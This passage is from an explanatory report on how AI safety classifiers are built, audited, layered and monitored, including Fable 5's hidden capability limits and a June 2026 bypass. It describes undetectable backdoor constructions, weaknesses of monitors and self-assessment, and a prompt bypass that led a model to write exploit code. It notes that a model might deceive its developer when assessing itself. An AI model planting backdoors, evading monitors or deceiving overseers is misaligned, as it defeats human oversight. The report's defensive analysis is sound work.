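Someone who has the classifier's weights can look for features that nobody would think to test for. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studied classifiers for malicious prompts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features. The researchers checked whether each of the 50 features that most influenced the verdict remained influential when they left a dataset out of the training. A feature that matters only when a particular dataset is included probably helps the classifier recognise that dataset rather than malicious prompts.

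By this measure, 28 per cent of the top features were shortcuts in a classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B, and 44 per cent in one based on Gemma 3 27B. The percentages depend on how much influence a feature may lose before it counts as a shortcut, and ranged from 14 to 56 per cent under stricter and looser limits. Most shortcuts came from datasets that contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. If every prompt from one source is malicious, the classifier can label them correctly in training just by recognising that source's formatting.

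A developer who finds an accidental criterion can usually weaken it with new training examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* included 1,260 pairs of texts to stop its classifiers from treating violent keywords as proof of harm, and 7,685 harmless texts to reduce false alarms. The developer then has to repeat the paired test on new texts, because the classifier may have learned the examples as exceptions and still apply the criterion elsewhere.

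### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development

Outside auditors need to be able to tell when a safeguard has acted. Anthropic at first designed Fable 5 so that users could not tell when they asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building the software that trains them or designing specialised chips. One paragraph of the 319-page system card of 9 June 2026 described this design, and Willison (2026) quoted the original wording the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Flags for cybersecurity and biology led to a visible fallback, but the safeguards for frontier model development would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by methods such as changing the prompt, shifting the model's activations or adjusting a small number of its weights.

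Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1 per cent of the traffic, the safeguards would affect about 30 per cent of their requests. AI developers probably send more requests than the average customer, which would lower the 30 per cent figure.

The paragraph disclosed the criterion, so a careful reader could have found it, but Anthropic did not disclose when it applied the criterion. A researcher who received a poor answer could not know whether the question was too hard, the model had made a mistake or a safeguard had interfered. Evaluators could not tell whether a low score on an AI development task reflected the model's ability or the strength of the intervention. They also could not exclude the affected tasks, as they could with visible fallbacks, because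 nothing marked those tasks.

A false alarm also did more damage than a mistaken refusal, because a user given a deliberately weakened answer might build on it instead of looking for help elsewhere. According to Anthropic's system card, early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, which a user would naturally have taken for faults in the model.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the loss of access "in an under the table fashion" appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others. Interconnects' *Claude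 Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters but called the hidden one the damaging part.

Anthropic gave way on 10 June, apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and revised the system card the next day. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company cited its ban on using Claude to build competing models, as well as national security risks such as helping adversaries optimise their own chips.

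ChatGPT users had encountered a milder version of this problem in September 2025, when OpenAI began switching individual messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model. OpenAI had announced plans to do this, but the app did not show when each switch happened, and subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed the change in replies before OpenAI explained it. They could at least ask ChatGPT which model was answering. Asking would not have helped with Fable 5, because the same model produced both the normal and the weakened answers.

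### Whether a safeguard should be visible

In a statement that Willison quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic explained why it had hidden the intervention. It said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, and that making them robust takes time. The company said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives.

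An attacker who sees a flag knows that the attempt has failed, and automated attackers use this feedback effectively. Hiding the flag helps most against someone who cannot judge the answer. For example, a novice who wants to make a weapon may not recognise that the instructions have been weakened, and so may not know to try again.

People who build language models can run the code they receive and measure whether training gets faster. Detecting the intervention this way would have taken longer than reading a notice, but many could have done it. Hiding the safeguard therefore protected less against the experts it targeted than it would have against novices, and users who triggered it by accident had no reason to investigate.

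Outsiders also could not check the claim of very few false positives. Users cannot complain about an intervention they don't know about, and complaints were one way people discovered the faults in Fable 5's visible classifiers. Anthropic warned that the visible version might raise more false alarms at first, but users could see and report them.

A developer can tell users which subject is restricted and mark each affected answer without publishing the classifier's scores, threshold or training examples. If immediate notice would help attackers, the developer could instead give an independent auditor a confidential log of interventions. A random sample of 400 would let the auditor estimate the share of false alarms to within about 5 percentage points. There is a case for withholding some detail from users when the subject is weapons, but the Fable 5 episode gives little reason to hide that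 a safeguard has acted on ordinary technical work.

### Criteria that someone planted

Sampling and paired tests work well on criteria the classifier learned by accident, because nobody has tried to conceal them. But a person who tampers with the training can choose a trigger that no ordinary text contains. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, it is possible to hide such tampering from an auditor completely.

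Their general construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that software can check with a public key. The malicious trainer adds such a check to an ordinary classifier, which then gives the verdict the trainer wants on any input with a valid signature and behaves exactly as before on all others. An auditor who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to detect the change. At a common level of security, that would take around 2¹²⁸ guesses, or about 10²⁵ years at a million guesses a second.

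An auditor with the weights might notice the added check. For certain training methods, however, the researchers prove that a trainer who follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data, and tampers only with the random numbers, can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the architecture, weights and training data. The proof covers methods based on random features, which are much simpler than fine-tuning a language model. It shows that a clean inspection does not, in general, guarantee that a classifier has no backdoor, though it does not show that every safety classifier can hide one this well.

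The kind of backdoor an attacker can plant depends on their access. Someone who controls the whole training process can build in a signature check, while someone who can only add bad examples to the training data has to rely on what the classifier learns from them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), as its title indicates, distinguishes backdoors planted through training data from cryptographically protected ones.

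An auditor can still estimate how often the classifier applies unlisted criteria to ordinary traffic. If people check a random sample of 10,000 decisions and find none that depends on an unlisted criterion, such decisions probably make up less than 0.03 per cent of similar traffic. This holds even if the classifier has a backdoor, because ordinary users do not trigger it. But the check gives no protection against someone who has the key to the backdoor and needs to get only one text through.

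To address that risk, the auditor has to examine how the classifier was made. The developer can record who supplied the data and code, generate the random numbers itself and, for an important classifier, repeat the training on machines that the original contractor does not control. A company that cannot do this can have software reword each text and run the classifier on both versions, since a signature depends on exact characters and is unlikely to survive rewording. Blocking a text if the classifier flags either version will raise more false alarms. Adding a second classifier from an unrelated supplier will also raise more false alarms, but an attacker would then have to tamper with both classifiers to get a text through.

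## Combining the classifier with explicit rules

When an audit finds that a classifier applies an unwanted criterion, the developer has to retrain and retest it, because nobody can simply delete a criterion from the weights. Rules that the system consults while it runs are easier to correct. A developer can give these rules to a model that reads them before each verdict, write them as program code, turn them into logical formulas for checking an answer, or use them to decide who may use the guarded model.

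### A classifier that reads its policy

gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released for download in October 2025, takes two inputs, a written policy and the text to judge under it. Unlike a conventional classifier, which learns only from labelled examples, it reasons about the policy in writing and then gives a verdict, which can include the number of the rule it applied.

The publisher of the detective novels could write rule S1, which restricts any answer that identifies the murderer, and rule S2, which permits accusations that the book later disproves. An answer about chapter two, where the detective wrongly accuses the doctor, should be allowed under S2. If the model blocks it under S1, the author can cite S2. If the publisher decides to allow spoilers for books over fifty years old, an editor adds a sentence to the rules, and the model reads it with the next answer.

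OpenAI uses an internal version, Safety Reasoner, in this way. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Other developers can start from the ready-made policies for protecting teenagers that OpenAI published in March 2026 in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, which are written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

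Reasoning about every text takes a lot of computing. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16 per cent of OpenAI's total compute, adding about 19 per cent to everything else (16 ÷ 84). Anthropic estimated roughly 1 per cent for its probe and text classifier, though they cover far fewer subjects. OpenAI uses the topic filter described earlier to limit the compute needed.

The policy also has to be fairly short. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the model can handle about 10,000 tokens, but that policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best in early tests. The constitution for Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifier, with more than a hundred permitted entries, would probably need shortening. Adding more policies to the same prompt reduced accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

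OpenAI acknowledges in its launch post that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. The user guide goes further and says that a classifier trained on thousands of examples will "likely perform better". OpenAI gives no figures for either statement.

The comparisons OpenAI describes are of gpt-oss-safeguard with general-purpose models and Safety Reasoner. In one, each model judged texts under several policies at once, and a result counted only if it was right under all of them. This test is strict, since a model that is right 95 per cent of the time on each of ten policies would pass only about 60 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard did better than gpt-5-thinking, a general model that OpenAI describes as larger. On ToxicChat,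 gpt-5-thinking was slightly ahead. The safety scores in OpenAI's technical report are not relevant here because they measure how gpt-oss-safeguard behaves as a chatbot.

Policy readers have done better in independent tests when the rules were unusual. In Zhao and colleagues' test with various countries' AI laws and guidelines, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model had more than twice the recall of Qwen3Guard-8B, a conventional classifier, though part of its lead came from flagging more content overall. The test also suited a model that could read the relevant rule. A policy reader is therefore attractive for a new or changing policy with few examples, but a trained classifier is probably more accurate as well as cheaper once the policy is settled and there are plenty of examples.

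### How far to trust its reasons

With gpt-oss-safeguard, a learned system still applies the policy. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness, argues that a learned judge can be sound only with some probability, where "sound" means never accepting something that breaks the rules. By this standard, gpt-oss-safeguard does not turn a policy into explicit rules, because nobody can work out its verdict from the policy alone.

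Defenders of gpt-oss-safeguard can reply that the developer can change the policy at once and check the model's stated reasons. But changing the policy helps only if the model follows it. In the rule-deletion experiment described earlier, DynaGuard-8B, which also reads a policy, usually gave the same verdict after the rule was deleted. A developer can repeat the experiment with gpt-oss-safeguard by taking 200 blocked texts, deleting the cited rule for each and running the model again. If 150 of the texts now pass, those blocks depended on the cited rule. The other 50 must have come from another rule or from what the model learned in training.

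A classifier's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its verdict. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. That reward does not penalise a wrong explanation if the verdict is right. Wang and Song's models gave different reasons for the same hateful sentence when only the named group differed.

A reason can still be useful as a justification, even if it did not cause the verdict. If the model cites S1, an editor can check whether the answer identifies the murderer. If the answer does not, the block was wrong under the policy and the author's appeal should succeed. This helps with false alarms much more than with misses, because in the output format that OpenAI suggests, the rule field is empty for a text that passes, so the editor has no stated reason to check. The developer could also ask for reasons on a sample of passed texts.

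A readable policy also lets outsiders find mistakes in it. The user guide includes a sample spam policy with severity levels 0, 2, 3 and 4, and an instruction to lower the severity by one level in unclear cases. An unclear case at level 2 would drop to level 1, which the policy does not define. A programmer coding this rule would soon notice the gap, but a language model will return a verdict anyway, and that verdict may vary from one run to the next.

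### Rules written as a program

Code removes this uncertainty for conditions that software can test exactly. Osprey, an open-source rules engine from the online-safety organisation ROOST, checks each event on a service against conditions set by the service's operator and takes a specified action. A rule might block an account that sends more than 500 requests in a minute. Anyone with the rule and the log can confirm that decision, and the check takes almost no computation.

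Such rules handle satire, coded language and borderline cases poorly. OpenAI therefore suggests that Osprey call gpt-oss-safeguard when a case is ambiguous. Osprey then logs which rule called the model, along with the policy category and reason the model returned. The weak point is the rule that decides which cases are ambiguous. If Osprey calls the model only when a text contains a chemical's name, a text that uses only a nickname for the chemical never reaches the model.

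NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, another open-source toolkit, lets developers write rules for how a conversation proceeds. The publisher could specify that whenever a reader asks who the murderer is, the assistant replies with a hint from a fixed list, so that every possible reply is known in advance. But the software first has to recognise "Was it the doctor?" as that kind of question, typically by comparing the message with sample phrases or using a language model. If it fails to recognise the reader's wording, the rule isn't triggered.

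Writing and maintaining the code takes skill, but a language model can do some of the work. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads a policy and writes a separate check for each rule, along with a list of when to run each one. The model does this before the service starts, so people can read and test the code, and the same input always produces the same result. In one version, the model also writes a formal specification and a proof that the code meets it, using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof does not show that the specification means the same as the English policy.

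### Proving that an answer fits the rules

Amazon sells a service that checks an AI model's answer by logical proof. A customer uploads a document, such as a company's leave policy, and a language model turns it into variables and formulas. Suppose the document grants parental leave only after 12 months of service:

eligible ⇒ months of service ≥ 12.

An employee with nine months of service asks the company's chatbot about taking leave, and the chatbot says the employee is eligible. Another language model translates the exchange into "months of service = 9" and "eligible = true". A solver, a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, proves that these values contradict the formula and reports which rule the answer breaks. Unlike a classifier's score, this result is a deduction that anyone can repeat.

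AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises up to 99 per cent accuracy at detecting correct responses. A check that accepted every answer would detect all the correct ones, so a buyer also needs to know how many wrong answers the AWS check accepts.

The proof covers only what the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The service might mark this claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. It would have the same difficulty with weapons, because no one can read a value for "dangerous" off a text. Formal checks are better suited to conditions such as dates, amounts and eligibility.

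The AWS service works only in US English and needs the complete answer, so it cannot check text while the guarded model is still writing. Each check costs money and adds a delay that grows with the number of variables. AWS warns that the service does not detect manipulated input and recommends running it alongside ordinary content filters.

The translation into logic is less certain than the proof that follows. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might translate this as requiring any valid credential, certificates on both sides of the connection, or certificates plus a signed token that authorises payments. If the service must follow card-industry rules that require proof of authorisation for payments, the first translation is too weak and would let through requests that the writer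 meant to stop. A translation that is too strict blocks some legitimate requests but is still safe to enforce.

Acar and Goldweber, working at AWS, tested ways of choosing between translations of 20 security rules, with experts judging the results. Choosing the meaning shared by most of the model's attempts gave an unsafe rule in 25 per cent of cases, and having a model pick the most consistent attempt did so in 10 per cent. Their own method orders the candidates from strict to lax, starts with a strict one, and moves to a laxer one only if a language model judges that the extra cases the laxer one allows still satisfy the original sentence. This method was safe in all 20 cases, although with so few cases the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. In a further 152 cases, they confirmed three unsafe choices, which they call a lower bound because they inspected only the choices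 that another model had flagged.

Software can easily check whether a formula is well formed. Checking that it keeps the meaning of the text is still an open challenge, according to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026). People can review the translation of the policy once, before the service uses it. But the service also has to translate every new answer, and nobody reviews those translations before the proof runs.

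### Rules about who may ask

The text of a request does not show whether its sender has permission to break into a server. Anthropic and OpenAI deal with this by vetting customers in advance. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Work it is meant to allow | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
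| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to customers approved through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A parallel programme for the life sciences offers safeguards designed for professional research and leaves the other safeguards in place. Anthropic had enrolled that programme's first participants by September. Axios reports that OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. In one of its biology programmes, OpenAI gives vetted users more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks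 help with weapons.

In the earlier example, 950 of the 1,000 people who asked for help getting into a server had the owner's permission. If 600 of the 950 pass the vetting, along with 2 of the 50 who lacked permission, the service can help 600 honest testers and still refuse 48 of the 50. The remaining 350 honest testers are no better off than before.

Some of those 350 people will be unable to meet the conditions. An independent researcher cannot apply for Red Team Access. A small testing firm may need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Approved customers also give up some privacy, because Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Biologists, whom Anthropic limited to its Opus-class models for professional research, had to wait for their programme to open.

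An access rule fails when the wrong person uses an approved account. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic considered abuse of exemptions unlikely but paid outside firms to look for leaked access keys, especially from exempt organisations. Defense Access now requires organisations to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key could be used for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to have a named person responsible for insider threats.

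Approval also does not prove that each later request is legitimate. An in-house red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but a dishonest member could still enter the address of a system that nobody has approved. Anthropic therefore keeps some prohibitions in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent, though the last stops only people who state their intent. An earlier version of the programme likewise ruled out exemptions for ransomware and large-scale data theft.

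### Which layer prevails

If a service has several layers, its developer has to decide what happens when their results conflict. A second layer may be able to block an output the first would deliver, release one the first would block, or send the case to a person.

Letting a policy reader release flagged answers can remove most false alarms. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, the classifier flagged 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 5,000 harmless ones. Suppose the policy reader releases 90 per cent of the harmless flagged answers and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the harmful ones. False alarms fall from 5,000 to 500, but the number of harmful answers that reach users rises from 5 to about 10. Whether this is a good trade depends on the subject, and a developer might well refuse it for weapons.

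A person could check every disagreement before the answer goes out, but they would have to read about 4,505 answers to find 5 harmful ones. Human review is more practical for the few cases that the model marks as unclear, and OpenAI recommends that the policy include a way to send these to a reviewer. OpenAI also advises developers to state which policy takes precedence when two conflict. Its sample spam policy applies the most severe policy when a text also shows signs of abuse, violence or illicit behaviour.

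Amazon's formal checks report a contradiction but do not block the answer. The customer decides what to do about it, so a company that ignores the reports gets no protection from them.

Anthropic warns approved customers in its access programme that they may still run into refusals and classifier blocks on work that their tier allows. A written permission is of little use to a customer if the classifier blocks the work anyway and nobody is available to correct the mistake. The developer can reduce such conflicts by retraining the classifier for each tier. It can also remove them by switching the classifier off for approved work, but then the classifier no longer offers protection if someone steals the account.

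A layer that can release blocked output should, where possible, rely on information the user cannot write, such as an account's verified status, which is harder to fake in a prompt. If a policy reader can overrule the classifier after reading the same conversation, an attacker who gets the policy reader to allow an output also gets past the classifier. Blocks based on exact evidence, such as a match with a known illegal image, should stand regardless of the learned layers' results.

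The order usually depends on how much compute each check needs. Exact rules can run first because they need almost none, followed by the classifier and then the policy reader on cases that still look suspicious. A formal check has to come last because it needs the complete answer.

### How much a second layer adds

If either layer can block, a harmful text gets through only when both miss it:

share missed by both = first layer's miss rate × share of those misses that the second layer also misses.

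Suppose each layer misses 5 per cent of harmful texts. If their errors are independent, the second layer misses 5 per cent of the texts the first one missed, so 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent get through both. If the second layer instead misses half of those texts, 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 per cent get through, ten times as many.

When both layers have the same miss rate *m*, the result depends on the correlation φ between their misses:

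share missed by both = *m*² + φ × *m*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, per 10,000 harmful texts |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25 |
| 0.1 | About 73 |
| 0.47 (half of the misses shared) | 250 |
| 1 (all misses shared) | 500 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the classifier's misses and the rules' misses almost triples the number of harmful texts that get past both. A developer who multiplies the two miss rates without measuring the overlap will usually underestimate that number.

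The best available measurements of overlap are the rank comparisons described earlier, in which Anthropic's probe and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the text classifier led to substantially fewer successful attacks than using either alone, whereas Cunningham and colleagues found only modest gains from combining two text classifiers. The probe was trained on the scores of another text classifier trained on the same kind of data, but its mistakes seem to have differed because it used the guarded model's activations.

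These measurements do not give a value for φ, because they compare the rankings of all the stored attacks, while the formula needs the overlap among misses at the chosen thresholds. The researchers also picked the best weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to measure the gain, which makes the gain look larger than it is. This bias is probably small for the probe and the text classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well.

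A policy reader will probably miss many of the same cases as a conventional text classifier. Both read the same words, so a disguise that hides the meaning from one may hide it from the other. An access rule relies on documents and account records, which clever wording can't change. But no layer will reliably stop a kind of harm that the developer left out of the policy they are all based on.

False alarms add up as well. If each layer flags 0.05 per cent of harmless texts and either can block, together they block up to 0.1 per cent of them. The developer can avoid this by blocking only when both layers flag a text, but then a harmful text gets through if either layer misses it. If each layer misses 5 per cent of harmful texts, the combined miss rate is 9.75 per cent when their errors are independent and 7.5 per cent when they share half their misses.

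A fair comparison therefore allows a single layer as many false alarms as two layers produce together. Suppose that lowering the first classifier's threshold until it flags 0.1 per cent of harmless texts would cut its misses from 5 to 3 per cent. Adding a second layer instead would cut them to 2.5 per cent if that layer also missed half of what the first one misses, which may not justify the cost of running another system. If the two layers' misses were independent, the figure would fall to 0.25 per cent.

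To find out which case applies, the developer can run the second layer on texts that the first one missed. If the first layer misses 5 per cent of harmful texts, the developer needs about 2,000 harmful texts to collect 100 misses. If 50 of those also get past the second layer, it probably misses between 40 and 60 per cent of the texts that the first one misses. The test should include attacks designed to get past both layers, because an attacker who knows about the second one will try them.

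## Monitoring the classifier in use and responding when it is bypassed

A test before launch measures one version of a classifier on one set of texts. After launch, customers find new uses for the model, attackers find new ways to disguise harmful text, and engineers change the software around the model and the classifier. The developer has to notice when the earlier results no longer hold, and act quickly when somebody gets past the classifier.

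### What the number of flags reveals

Every service can count its flags. Suppose the 10 million exchanges in the earlier example, with their 5,095 flags, are one day's traffic. On 19 days out of 20, chance moves such a count by up to about twice its square root, or 143. A day with 6,000 flags therefore needs an explanation. Someone may be attacking the service, but a large university may also have started its virology course, or a poisoning in the news may have prompted thousands of harmless questions. If the jump follows an update, the developer checks that update first. The developer also breaks the count down by subject, language, customer and software version, and reads a sample of the new flags.

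The daily number of flags is nearly useless for finding outputs that the classifier misses. Even if recall fell from 95 to 50 per cent, as in the earlier example, there would be only 45 fewer flags a day, which is well within the normal variation.

A developer can detect some failures by sending stored attacks through the live service every day from an ordinary account. If the classifier normally blocks 190 of 200 attacks and one day blocks only 100, something has broken, but a fall to 186 could easily be chance. These checks find outages and faulty updates, but not new kinds of attack.

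Such checks could have caught a failure at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use switched off blocking for contractors' chats. It also switched off logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". A count of flags by customer should have shown none for a very large channel. Anthropic conceded that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

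The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. How reassuring this is depends on Sonnet 5's recall, because reading flagged transcripts cannot reveal misuse in the ones it failed to flag.

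### Looking for misses afterwards

Reading a random sample of the exchanges the classifier allowed is impractical when harm is rare. In the example, 5 harmful exchanges got through among almost 10 million, so a reviewer would have to read about 2 million to find one. The developer needs some way to choose which exchanges reviewers read.

Developers usually monitor a classifier in use by running a slower, more powerful one after the user has the answer. Because nobody is waiting for it, the second classifier can read the whole conversation and compare it with others from the same account. Its false alarms take up a reviewer's time instead of interrupting a customer. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so developers should use their more powerful models for the subtle cases. It also notes that outsiders have no access to the leading companies'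 monitoring systems, so they can't easily establish how robust those systems are.

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic describe a system in which a model summarises each conversation and then summarises the summaries. A reviewer can then see, for example, that one customer is running hundreds of fake accounts, even though each task looks ordinary. They built the system for computer use, the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and present it as early research.

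All of these methods need stored conversations, but some business customers have agreements that Anthropic won't keep theirs. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the company released a product for these customers in public beta in November. It flags misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

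Outside reports are especially valuable because they do not depend on the developer's classifiers. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists bug bounties for weaknesses in its classifiers and an email address where any user can report a jailbreak. Victims, police and other companies also report cases. If outsiders report 40 harmful conversations and the developer's monitoring had already flagged 28 of them, the monitoring's recall on such cases is about 70 per cent, with a likely range of 55 to 82. The estimate may not apply to other kinds of harm, since outsiders are much more likely to notice a fraud with victims than someone quietly planning a weapon.

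A company's own list of the misuse it stopped does not show how much it missed. When Anthropic published a report on misuse in September 2026, AP (2026) quoted its assurance that it had blocked each malicious activity it identified and shared information with authorities and industry partners. That assurance does not cover activity the company failed to identify.

### A model that rates its own conversations

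*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) describes a cheap way to review every conversation by having Claude rate it. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation includes a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation.

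When the guarded model is instructed to assess a conversation it has just read, the software still holds the intermediate results in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and generate the short assessment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), puts the added computation at less than 2 per cent. A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation again. Users do not see the guarded model's assessment, and it does not enter the rest of the conversation.

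According to Ifeng, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the full safety rules to write example assessments for Claude to learn from. Only the assessments counted towards the training loss, so that Claude would not learn to imitate the harmful messages above them. In a second stage, Claude earned rewards for assessments with the right format, verdict, category, subcategory and refusal status, and for a priority close to its teacher's.

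On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The stronger classifier is a language model that follows a written prompt. According to Ifeng, recall rose with model size, from about 16 per cent for the smallest of four models to 96 per cent for the largest, at the same false-alarm rate. When the researchers removed all examples of cyber attacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on those subjects hardly fell. The model apparently uses its existing knowledge of harm, which is useful against misuse that nobody has listed yet.

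The 78 per cent is a rate of agreement with another classifier, so it reveals nothing about harmful conversations that both of them missed. Let *s* be the share of all harmful conversations that the stronger classifier flags, and *x* the share of its misses that self-assessment flags. If the 78 per cent holds for the truly harmful conversations among those it flagged, then

true recall = 0.78 × *s* + *x* × (1 − *s*).

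| Stronger classifier's recall (*s*) | Share of its misses that self-assessment flags (*x*) | True recall of self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 74% |
| 80% | 50% | 72% |
| 80% | 0% | 62% |
| 50% | 0% | 39% |

The published result is compatible with every row. There is some reason to expect a low *x* because, as Ifeng points out, a model that learned from a stronger model's assessments also learned that model's blind spots. The comparison also counts it as a false alarm when self-assessment catches a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed. A developer can avoid both problems by testing with conversations from red-teamers, whose intentions are known.

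Self-assessment has nevertheless found misuse that Anthropic's other tools had not. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse since June and helped improve the company's other classifiers. Ifeng reports that it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led to a group using Claude Code to automate investment scams. Both cases involved a large volume of misuse, which is easier to find than a single dangerous conversation.

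A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, twenty times the 0.05 per cent in the earlier example, would be far too high for blocking answers. It would produce 100,000 false flags in 10 million harmless conversations. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends reviewers the accounts with several high-priority flags in a day. An innocent account with 100 conversations would get one false flag on average, and its chance of getting five or more is about 0.3 per cent if the flags are independent. An account with 100 harmful conversations would get about 78 flags. Grouping helps much less against someone who asks once or spreads the work over many accounts. It also singles out honest security firms, whose flags are not independent, so the instruction can include a list of authorised targets.

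Self-assessment used as a live filter cut attackers' success rate only from 79 to 54 per cent. Ifeng explains that attackers who can see a block learn what triggered it and try again, and the adaptive tests described earlier support this. Assessment in the background gives attackers no such feedback, but it comes too late to stop the answer.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises a different objection, that a prompt that has persuaded the model to help may still influence it when it judges the conversation a moment later. A small separate classifier understands less, but the prompt has not already persuaded it to help. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check, which seems right because their weaknesses differ. The objection is more serious when the model is assessing its own conduct, because a model that deceived its user could also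 deceive its developer in the assessment.

### Three weeks in June 2026

Anthropic had to deal with a reported bypass within days of releasing Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude, had found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns that week.

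On Friday 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Dong's *美国“前沿模型武器化”思路“昭然若揭”*, which is based on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national access. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that foreign militaries might use for intelligence, but did not give the specific reason for the order.

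The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers volunteer their most advanced models for government examination for up to a month before release. The June letter, by contrast, was compulsory and applied to models already in use.

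Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Poireault reported that these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Constantin (2026) noted in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, evidently because the government trusted the people who would use it.

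Meanwhile, Anthropic trained the new classifier described earlier, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms in coding. Anthropic expects any information that still gets through to be too vague to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

### How serious the bypass was

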